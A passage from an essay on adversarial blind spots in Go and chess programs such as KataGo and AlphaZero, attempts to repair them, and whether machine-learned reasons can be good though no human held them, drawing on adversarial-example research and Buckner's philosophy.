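Training does very little to push a program from the first method to the second. Suppose rings decide one self-play game in 10,000, and the program always misjudges them. Fixing the error would win it at most one more game in 10,000, a gain of less than a tenth of an Elo point. But with the same error, the program would lose every game against an opponent who always builds a ring.

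A program's rating is an average over the opponents it has met, so it doesn't show which of the two methods the program uses. This weakens any argument that a program's reasons are good because it plays well. Checking the network on new self-play positions would not reveal the error either, because rings are just as rare there. The teaching test of Schut and colleagues has the same limitation because it uses positions from AlphaZero's own games.

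Every Go program must have some weaknesses, because the game is too large for anyone to play perfectly. This weakness is unusual because the mistakes are obvious to people and lose whole games, and opponents can provoke them at will. It isn't a reason to distrust KataGo's judgment of an early 3-3 invasion, for example, where strong opponents have tested its choices many times.

### Other programs and a human pupil

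Wang and colleagues also played their adversary, without further training, against two other programs. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. These win rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat such programs, and the adversary was still choosing its moves by predicting KataGo's replies. Human players later used the same method to beat the programs FineArt and Sai.

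All these programs appear to have learned mainly by AlphaZero-style self-play, and they share the blind spot. Their agreement on a move is therefore weaker evidence for it than agreement among independent judges would be. The same applies when professionals check their ideas with several engines.

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player on the research team, learned the method by studying the adversary's games. Without computer help, he won 14 of 15 games on a public server against the strongest KataGo-based bot there. He also beat the bot after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a professional would beat any human or machine almost every time. He beat KataGo and Leela Zero as well when each used 100,000 simulations per move.

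Pelrine's plan is to place a small group for the program to surround, encircle the stones that surround it, and then secure their capture before the program defends them. Meanwhile, he has to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to win the game.

This is a transfer of knowledge from machine to person, like the one Schut and colleagues attempted with the grandmasters, but the evidence for it is much stronger. Pelrine used the idea in whole games, against programs the adversary had not trained on, while giving them a handicap too large to overcome by ordinary good play. What he learned also meets Schut and colleagues' definition of a concept.

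But the plan he learned exploits a weakness in programs like KataGo and is useful only for beating them. It would fail against a competent human, who would save the ring. For anyone who learns from a program, it matters whether a new idea is sound Go or works only because certain opponents make particular mistakes.

### Attempts to repair it

In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08 per cent of KataGo's self-play games from positions with rings. He chose the positions by hand and varied the number of liberties and eyes. Six months later, the adversary won none of 400 games against the updated program with a modest search. After Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won again with a slightly different ring, at the side of the board instead of in the corner.

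In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of KataGo and two more ambitious repairs. They trained new adversaries against each repaired program. The first row of the table shows the earlier result of Wang and colleagues.

| Repair | Won by the new adversary | Program's simulations per move |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in self-play, up to May 2023 | 47% | 4,096 |
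| The same, up to December 2023 | 65% | 4,096 |
| The same with newer attacks added, up to May 2024 | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of alternating attack and defence | 42% | 65,536 |
| A transformer in place of convolutions | 78% | 65,536 |

The rows differ in adversary as well as program, so they don't show which repair worked best. For instance, the same adversary won only 27 per cent of games against the December 2023 version at 65,536 simulations, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

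Over the nine rounds of repair, KataGo played 18 per cent of its training games against the latest adversary, which then trained against the improved KataGo. The final KataGo won most games against the eight earlier adversaries but not against the ninth. A new adversary that had never played the intermediate versions won 81 per cent of games when KataGo used 512 simulations, but only 4 per cent when it used 4,096. The repair therefore gave some protection when KataGo had time to search.

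One explanation for the blind spot is that a network built from convolutions might learn a local method of judging groups that fails on large ones. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a transformer, which can relate any point on the board to any other. They trained it by self-play until it won two of three games against professionals, and it still misjudged rings, even on a small 11×11 board.

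This rules out convolutions as the only cause, though a transformer could also learn to count around a ring. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which a program faces only opponents that play as it does and so rarely has to deal with a ring.

They also found a "gift" attack, which does not use a ring. KataGo gives away two stones as if it could capture one back, but the rule against repeating a board position forbids the recapture. The attack won 91 per cent of games at 512 simulations, but it won less often with more search.

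Most of the new attacks use a ring that a Go player would recognise at once. The small group inside may vary in size, or the ring may be longer, but a person defends in much the same way. After each repair, KataGo handles the kinds of ring it was trained on but fails on new ones. By the standard of Schut and colleagues' beak example, it has learned many particular rings without learning the concept.

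*Beyond the Board*, an account by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that finding new attacks on the repaired programs took more computing than attacking the undefended program. Defending against one fixed attack takes little computing, so defending against a much larger and more varied collection of attacks might eventually remove the weakness. In the version of their paper published in April 2025, Tseng and colleagues still conclude that no repair they tested withstands an opponent that adapts to it. As of October 2026, no later repair appears to have overturned that conclusion.

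### Stones that should change nothing

Lan and colleagues found simpler mistakes. They took positions from recorded games and added one or two meaningless stones, usually in areas that one player already controlled. They counted a stone as meaningless if playing it changed the win probability by at most 0.1 compared with passing, according to KataGo with 800 simulations. An attack on a game succeeded if the program judged at least one of the game's positions correctly but made a serious mistake once the stones were added.

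Without search, two added stones misled each of four programs, including KataGo and Leela Zero, in at least 92 per cent of games. KataGo was harder to mislead with 50 simulations, but its evaluation still went wrong in 11 of 19 games and its choice of move in 13. Fifty simulations is just below the 64 at which Tseng and colleagues consider KataGo superhuman, so the result with search is for a program of about top human strength.

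Three amateur players checked 100 of the examples. They quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90 per cent of them. They could confirm every losing move that the networks chose without search, but only 70 per cent of those chosen with search.

Lan and colleagues traced many of the errors to the network's reliance on the opponent's last move. In a normal game, the last move is a good guide to where the next one should go, because strong players play where something is at stake, but a stone added in a settled area is a poor guide. They averaged the network's policy over the real order of moves and a changed one, which makes the last move less prominent. The success rate of one-stone attacks on KataGo's choice of move fell from 84 to 58 per cent, and that of two-stone attacks from 100 to 89.

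Wang and colleagues object that these positions are unrealistic, because the added history makes it look as if KataGo had just played a pointless move. Lan and colleagues admit that they can't steer a real game into them. The examples therefore threaten KataGo's results less than the ring does, but they are good evidence that it uses a feature that usually matters, but not always.

### Positions that chess engines misjudge

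Some known errors in chess come from search. *Chess AI* (2021) gave Leela Chess Zero a composed puzzle with a forced checkmate. After examining 60 million positions, the program estimated only a 5.9 per cent chance of winning with its preferred move. It had spent 92.5 per cent of its search on a capture on e3 and 7.4 per cent on the winning move, a check on f6. The policy head had rated the capture about twice as likely to be best, and the check wins only after a long line that includes a sacrifice.

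Such puzzles are hard for people too, so this failure is less embarrassing than the one with the ring. It shows that a low starting probability can mislead the search. AlphaGo's move 37 started with a much lower probability, but AlphaGo still chose it because the early search results were good. A sacrifice looks bad until the search reaches the mate.

*Impartial Games* (2022) finds a more regular weakness. Leela often misjudges zugzwang, where any move harms the player who must make it, and positions that depend on whether a player can waste one move. In a game against Stockfish 12, Leela failed to recognise a forced mate in five, which a conventional alpha-beta search typically finds almost instantly. Winning most middlegames doesn't depend on whether the number of spare moves is odd or even, so a network can become very strong while judging such positions badly.

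Errors can also show up in positions where nobody knows the right answer. If a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating the board 90 degrees can't change who is winning. A program that evaluates the two versions differently must be wrong about at least one. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) applies this idea to Leela Chess Zero. It also uses 400,000 middlegame positions from master games for related checks, such as whether mirroring a position changes its evaluation.

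*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reviews similar tests of chess engines. One, on more than 40,000 positions, revealed noticeable inconsistencies of every kind tested. In another, which used deeper searches and positions from real games, Stockfish was much more consistent. Since both the depth and the positions changed, it's unclear how much of the improvement came from each.

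## Whether a reason can be good although no human had it

A program's strength does not guarantee that its reasons are good. KataGo won for years with a way of judging groups of stones that fails when a group forms a ring. A reason also isn't bad just because grandmasters overlooked it. Its quality depends on how it bears on whether the answer is correct.

### Right for the wrong reason

Suppose a classifier learns to recognise pneumonia from the X-rays of two hospitals. Hospital A takes the serious cases, and 900 of its 1,000 images show pneumonia. Hospital B screens the general public, and 100 of its 1,000 images do. Staff at hospital A also place a metal letter on every image. A classifier that answers "pneumonia" whenever it finds the letter will be right on 1,800 of the 2,000 images and about as accurate on new images from the same hospitals. At a third hospital that puts the letter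 on every image, it will diagnose every patient with pneumonia.

When this classifier diagnoses pneumonia in a patient at hospital A who has it, it is right for the wrong reason, because it would have given the same answer if the patient's lungs had been clear.

The word "reason" has two meanings here. The letter is the explanatory reason for the classifier's answer, while the justifying reason is the shadow on the patient's lung, which makes the answer correct. When a competent doctor answers because of the shadow, the shadow is both.

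An explanatory reason explains what a particular doctor, player or program did. A justifying reason is a fact about the case that supports a decision, and it can exist without anyone knowing it. For example, many seven-piece chess endgames were wins long before programmers built the tablebases that prove it.

Schut and colleagues applied this distinction when they marked a grandmaster's right move as a wrong answer if the reasoning was wrong. AlphaZero does not comment on its moves, so they could not mark its answers the same way.

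### The argument

The argument for good reasons that no human had runs as follows.

1. In some positions, AlphaZero's move is better than the move experts choose.
2. AlphaZero chooses that move because of some feature of the position.
3. Experts do not use that feature.
4. The feature bears on winning, and continues to do so in new positions.

If all four statements are true of even one move, a reason can be good even if no human had it. Schut and colleagues don't present the argument this way, but their study offers evidence on each statement.

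The argument needs only one example, so it can hold even if many of the puzzles are doubtful. Its conclusion is also modest, since every idea in chess was once unused. The minority attack, for example, would have left opponents with weak pawns before anyone thought of playing it. AlphaZero would add a case in which a machine already acts on a good reason and people do not. It is much harder to tell whether a particular unfamiliar reason is a good one, like the shadow on the lung, or a coincidental one, like the letter in the corner.

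### Whether AlphaZero's move is better

Before sending out the puzzles, Schut and colleagues checked their quality, mostly with AlphaZero. They had it play each position out against itself and kept the position only if the average result agreed with AlphaZero's original estimate. They also rejected positions where the predicted result switched between win, draw and loss along the lines they planned to show. They removed by hand the positions that endgame tablebases solve, because these would be trivial. Removing them made sense for teaching, but those were the only positions where a source other than AlphaZero could have confirmed the answer with certainty.

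Self-play can contradict AlphaZero's estimate of a position, but it can't reveal an error that both sides share. If KataGo had played both sides of a position with a vulnerable ring of stones, the result would probably have supported its confident estimate, because neither side would have known how to attack the ring.

The lines that the grandmasters studied came from searches of at most 10,000 simulations. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second in its games against Stockfish, so 10,000 simulations correspond to about a sixth of a second of match play. A longer search can change the preferred move, as it did when AlphaZero switched from 30.c6 to 30.d5.

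The researchers also did not require AlphaZero's move to be clearly better than the next best, because they thought such a rule would leave mostly tactical puzzles and they considered the program's value estimates noisy. Schut and colleagues present one of the resulting puzzles as a shortcoming of their method, because AlphaZero plays 65.Rd1 but White has many other viable moves. The grandmaster wanted to put either the rook or the king on e1 and expected a draw, which is also how AlphaZero's lines end.

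Other puzzles are more convincing. In one, a grandmaster played Bxh7, a bishop sacrifice that opens an attack on the king, while AlphaZero played the quiet pawn move f3. According to Schut and colleagues, the sacrifice leads to a draw and f3 keeps White's advantage. After seeing AlphaZero's lines, the grandmaster called the sacrifice "too emotional" and agreed that f3 makes sense. The grandmaster had judged the position differently at least an hour earlier and had no obvious motive to give in, so the agreement is some outside evidence for f3.

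The grandmaster's objection to 58...g4 shows that "better" also depends on the aim. If "better" means a better result against perfect play, every chess position has a set of best moves, although in most positions nobody can prove which they are. By this standard 58...g4 is only as good as the other drawing moves, so it can't serve as an example in the argument. The case for 37.Qc1 is stronger, because the grandmaster's assessment of the result differs from AlphaZero's. The grandmaster thought Rxh5 was White's only way to equalise, whereas by AlphaZero's evaluation White keeps an advantage.

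### Whether the feature explains the choice

In the PNAS version, Schut and colleagues explain AlphaZero's choice of a line mathematically by saying that the line has the highest estimated value at each step. They add that there may be "many" conceptual explanations for the same choice. A concept vector represents one of them, which the optimisation selects because it is the simplest that fits.

Several explanations can fit a classifier's answers equally well. If the patients at hospital A usually lie down for their X-rays and those at hospital B stand, "the patient is lying down" predicts the answers as well as the metal letter does. To find out which cue the classifier uses, one could remove the letter from an image and see whether the answer changes.

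Amplification is a test of this kind, but Schut and colleagues report it only for human themes, so the vectors behind the grandmasters' puzzles may not affect AlphaZero's decisions.

A defender of the argument can answer that it doesn't depend on the vector. AlphaZero computes its move from the position and the moves that led to it, so some feature of them must account for the choice. This is true, but the feature may be a combination of thousands of details that never comes up again. Unless someone can say what the feature is, no one can check whether experts use it or whether it holds elsewhere.

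For 9.Bg5, changing the board gives better evidence than the vector does. The queen sacrifice works with Black's pawn on h6 and loses with it on h7, so the pawn's position is part of a justifying reason for the move. This doesn't show whether AlphaZero chose 9.Bg5 because of the pawn. It may have preferred the move for some other feature of the lines it searched.

Researchers with access to AlphaZero could test this by removing the concept vector's contribution from the latent representations throughout the search. If the program then returned to 9.Be3 but played the same moves as before in unrelated positions, the vector would be a good candidate for the program's reason.

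### Whether experts lacked the feature

The grandmasters' comments suggest that they had many of the ideas but gave them less weight. Schut and colleagues report that, after the lessons, the players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose another. The player who gave up Bxh7 for f3 described AlphaZero's conclusion as strong but "within [the] human perspective". In another puzzle, a grandmaster looked at several plans before finding AlphaZero's knight move to c5 and called it "by far the best move".

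AlphaZero's retreats are harder to fit into ordinary practice. In one opening position, it plays 10.Ndf4, moving a knight already in play again. In one line it then plays 12.Ng1, returning the other knight to its starting square so that it can come out again through e2. Chess manuals advise players to bring out all their pieces and get the king to safety before improving a piece that is already out. The grandmaster found 10.Ndf4 but missed 12.Ng1. Strong players do sometimes retreat a knight to a better route, so even here the idea is familiar.

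Two players who consider the same features can choose different moves because they weight those features differently. Suppose both judge a sacrifice only by material and activity, and the sacrifice gives up one pawn for 2.5 units of activity. A player who values a unit of activity at 0.3 pawns gets −1 + 0.75 = −0.25 and declines. One who values it at 0.6 pawns gets −1 + 1.5 = 0.5 and accepts.

If AlphaZero is like the player who accepts, the claim that experts do not use the feature is false. We can repair the argument by claiming instead that experts do not consider the feature strong enough to decide the move. The weight of a reason is part of the reason. A doctor who notices a shadow but thinks it too faint to matter disagrees with one who starts treatment because of it. The conclusion is then that a judgment about how much something matters can be good although no expert shares it. This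 is less exciting than an alien concept, but the chess evidence supports it better.

The claim that no human had a reason is also much stronger than the claim that one grandmaster missed a move. The players solved a quarter of the puzzles before any teaching, so for those puzzles at least one person already had a sufficient reason.

### Whether the feature holds in new positions

A feature can hold in new positions of the usual kind and fail in positions that an opponent has picked to make it fail. In machine learning, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, give definitions that separate the two. They treat a feature f as any function that turns an input x into a number, and write y for the correct label, which is +1 or −1. A feature is useful if, for some ρ above zero,

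E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ

where E is the average over ordinary inputs. It is robustly useful if, for some γ above zero,

E[min_δ y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ

where δ is any change that an opponent may make to the input, and the minimum picks the most damaging one.

Suppose a feature f and the label are each always +1 or −1, and they agree on 95 per cent of inputs. The average of f times the label is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, so f is very useful. If an opponent can always flip f with a permitted change to the input that leaves the correct label alone, the worst-case average is −1, so f is useful but not robust.

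KataGo's judgment of whether a group is safe resembles such a feature, with the adversary's choice of moves in the role of δ. The prototypes in the chess study come from AlphaZero's own games, so they can only show that a concept is useful in the first sense. Schut and colleagues mention in their preprint that AlphaZero may be vulnerable to altered positions, citing Lan and colleagues, but they did not test their concepts for this vulnerability.

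A reason can be good even if it sometimes fails, provided that whoever uses it can recognise its limits. "Bring your king to safety" is still a good reason in chess, although AlphaZero sometimes does well to ignore it. Strong players usually know the kinds of position in which such a principle fails. KataGo's estimate of its winning chances stayed high until the ring was almost lost, so it did not recognise the exception even when it was on the board.

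The same standard suits AlphaZero's concepts. If the program dropped a plan whenever a small change to the prototype position made the plan fail, the feature would matter to winning in the way the argument requires.

### The dispute over image classifiers

Researchers who study image recognition have argued about inhuman reasons since 2019. Their dispute began with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a classifier. In a well-known case, a change too small for people to see led a network to label a picture of a panda as a gibbon with 99.3 per cent confidence. Researchers usually saw such errors as flaws in the network, caused for instance by quirks of the training data.

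Ilyas and colleagues argued that the network was responding to patterns that do predict the label, though people can't see them. They called these patterns non-robust features. To test this, they slightly altered photographs until a standard classifier assigned each one to a different class. The classifier might now identify a picture of a dog as a cat, though it still looked like a dog to people. They labelled that picture "cat" and trained a new network on many pictures relabelled this way.

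Every label in this collection looks wrong to a person, yet the new network did well on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. It could only have learned this from the invisible alterations, so they must have carried information about real cats.

In one version the researchers chose the wrong classes at random, so the visible content did not help predict the label. In another they gave all pictures of one class the same wrong label. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) points out that the network could then have learned from the visible content instead, which would have made it misclassify ordinary photographs. The network still learned the invisible features in this second version.

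Ilyas and colleagues concluded that adversarial vulnerability is a "human-centric phenomenon". Training a classifier only for accuracy does not favor a tail or a pair of ears over any other pattern that predicts equally well. If they are right, image classifiers offer many examples of good reasons that no human had.

The philosopher Cameron Buckner questioned this step in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020). He accepts that the patterns are predictive but argues that a predictive pattern may still be an artefact, something the method of observation adds to the data. Lens flares in a photograph reveal where the light sources are, but nobody standing in the scene would see the flares. When Buckner lived in Germany, sunlight flickering through the trees on one of his cycling routes gave him migraines with visual disturbances. He had these disturbances nowhere else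 in the country, so they perfectly predicted that he was in that forest on a sunny day, but they were not a feature of the forest.

Buckner also warns against dismissing a feature because people can't perceive it. Many birds have an extra type of colour receptor, and plumage that looks dull to people can look vivid to the birds. Scientists who ignored these extra colours might be unable to understand the birds' courtship.

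Buckner connects the problem to Nelson Goodman's riddle about induction. Goodman called things "grue" if they are green before a certain time or blue after it. Every green emerald examined before that time supports "all emeralds are grue" as well as "all emeralds are green", so something else must explain why people expect the next one to be green. W. V. Quine answered that evolution shaped people to notice similarities that helped their ancestors survive. Buckner replies that this gives people some reason to trust the categories they find natural, but no reason to think that other categories would fail. The reason to trust natural categories is weaker in fields their ancestors never encountered, such as chess, where players' sense of what matters in a position comes from a few centuries of games against one another.

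Buckner proposes three ways to tell real features from artefacts. Researchers can work out which design choices in a network produce which kinds of feature, as they did with the checkerboard patterns that some image generators produce. They can look for the same feature with several very different methods (triangulation). They can also intervene on the feature and see whether anything else changes. For example, medication could have prevented Buckner's migraines without changing the forest.

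### What later work has answered

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) did something close to Buckner's triangulation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They again built collections of robust and non-robust images, then trained networks on them by four methods. One was ordinary training with labels, as in the earlier study. In the other three, which needed no labels, a network learned to match altered copies of an image, fill in hidden parts of an image, or remove added noise. The researchers then measured how well a simple classifier could use what each network had learned.

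For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the baseline was the accuracy with the unaltered images. With the method that suited it worst, the version with only non-robust features kept 31 per cent of that accuracy, while the version with robust features kept 79 per cent. In the original comparison, which used only training with labels, the two kinds of feature had scored almost the same, at 0.82 and 0.85.

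Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that work for one way of learning. They compare them to a backdoor, a meaningless pattern that someone plants in the training images so that a network associates it with a class. They also found that the supposedly robust features gave little protection against attack when networks learned them by other methods, so the two kinds of feature are less distinct than they first seemed.

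This is good evidence for Buckner's suspicion, but it isn't conclusive. Requiring a feature to work under every method could exclude real features that only some methods detect. Similarly, a biologist who accepted only the colours that all animals can see would exclude the additional colours that birds see.

Two other papers suggest that the question has no single answer. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some non-robust features respond to small patterns that look meaningless alone but are entangled with features people recognise, while others respond to accidental regularities in the data. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* adds "adversarial bugs", errors that use no predictive feature and come from blind spots in a particular network. Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for such cases in a footnote. KataGo's ring fits none of these descriptions exactly.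 It exploits a judgment that is usually predictive, like a non-robust feature, but people can see the ring easily, and several separately trained programs share the error.

In chess and Go, unlike in image recognition, anyone can check the outcome. Buckner points out that adversarial images are usually artificial, so there is often no fact about what they "really" show. If a person sees a panda and a network classifies the image as a gibbon, there was no animal in front of a camera to settle which is right. In a game, the rules settle such disagreements. KataGo's evaluation of the ring as safe was wrong because the adversary captured the ring, whatever anyone thought of the reasoning.

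This makes Buckner's tests easier to run in chess. A researcher can intervene by moving one pawn, then play out both the original position and the changed one. For triangulation, a conventional alpha-beta engine would be a better check than another program that learned by self-play, since programs that learn in the same way can share blind spots. Outside the tablebases, nobody can play out every line, so even a check by several engines is not proof. A good result also confirms only the move, not the reason for it. Still, a chess player can test a strange reason in ways that someone studying a photograph cannot test a pattern invisible to humans.

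### What teaching adds

Schut and colleagues define a concept partly by whether one agent can teach it to another. Being learnable is evidence that a reason is good, but not proof. If a student studies some examples and then finds more of the right moves in unseen positions, the positions probably share a pattern that can be learned, so the reason is less likely to be a collection of details that won't recur. A human student provides stronger evidence than an earlier copy of AlphaZero. Grandmasters learned chess in a different way and from different games, so an idea that also works for them is less likely to be a quirk of one network.

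But the student's score measures agreement with AlphaZero. If AlphaZero made a simple, consistent error, a student would learn it easily and pass the test. A network trained on KataGo's moves would probably learn to overrate the safety of ring-shaped groups. To separate good lessons from bad ones, researchers could have the student play on from the test positions against a strong opponent, before and after the lessons, and compare its scores.

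A good reason can also be impossible for people to learn. In an endgame that takes hundreds of moves to win, the full set of variations in the tablebase justifies each move, but no person can hold them all in mind. Buckner draws on work in the philosophy of science that treats ease of human understanding as only one virtue of an explanation, along with precision, factual accuracy and fit with background theory. An explanation could have the other virtues and still be useless to a player at the board.

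According to the preprint's abstract, the knowledge in AlphaZero is "ultimately not beyond human grasp". The experiment can't support this for AlphaZero's knowledge as a whole, because it included only concepts that a weaker network could learn.

Suppose a grandmaster learns one of these reasons and uses it in tournaments. By Schut and colleagues' definitions, the reason then moves from M−H, the knowledge only machines have, to M∩H, the knowledge that machines and humans share, even though it came from a machine. The lesson doesn't change the chess, so if the pawn on h6 is a good reason for 9.Bg5 afterwards, it was also a good reason before, when only the program played the move. A reason can therefore be good before any human has it, and this argument doesn't require the reason to stay mysterious.

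But the grandmaster may not have learned AlphaZero's reason. After seeing the solution, the player praised 9.Bg5 because it weakens Black's f5 advance and gives White a "hook", a pawn White can attack by advancing the g-pawn. Schut and colleagues stress the queen sacrifice instead. Both may justify the move, and AlphaZero's calculation may rest on either, both or something else. People can therefore learn a good reason from a machine even if it is not the machine's own reason.

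Schut and colleagues hope that methods like theirs could help extract knowledge from other superhuman systems. Their example is a system that diagnoses cancer more accurately than doctors, who could learn its grounds for a diagnosis and combine them with their own judgment. The chess study makes this more plausible, but it had advantages that medicine lacks, including fixed rules, centuries of recorded games and experts who can learn from examples without an explanation. The researchers did not try the method on any other system. Their filters also have a weakness that matters more where outcomes are hard to check. The metal letter in the corner of the X-rays could pass the filters as a new concept, because no doctor uses it and it would be very easy to teach. Doctors who learned it would agree with the classifier more often, and only images from a hospital that uses the letter differently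 would reveal the mistake.
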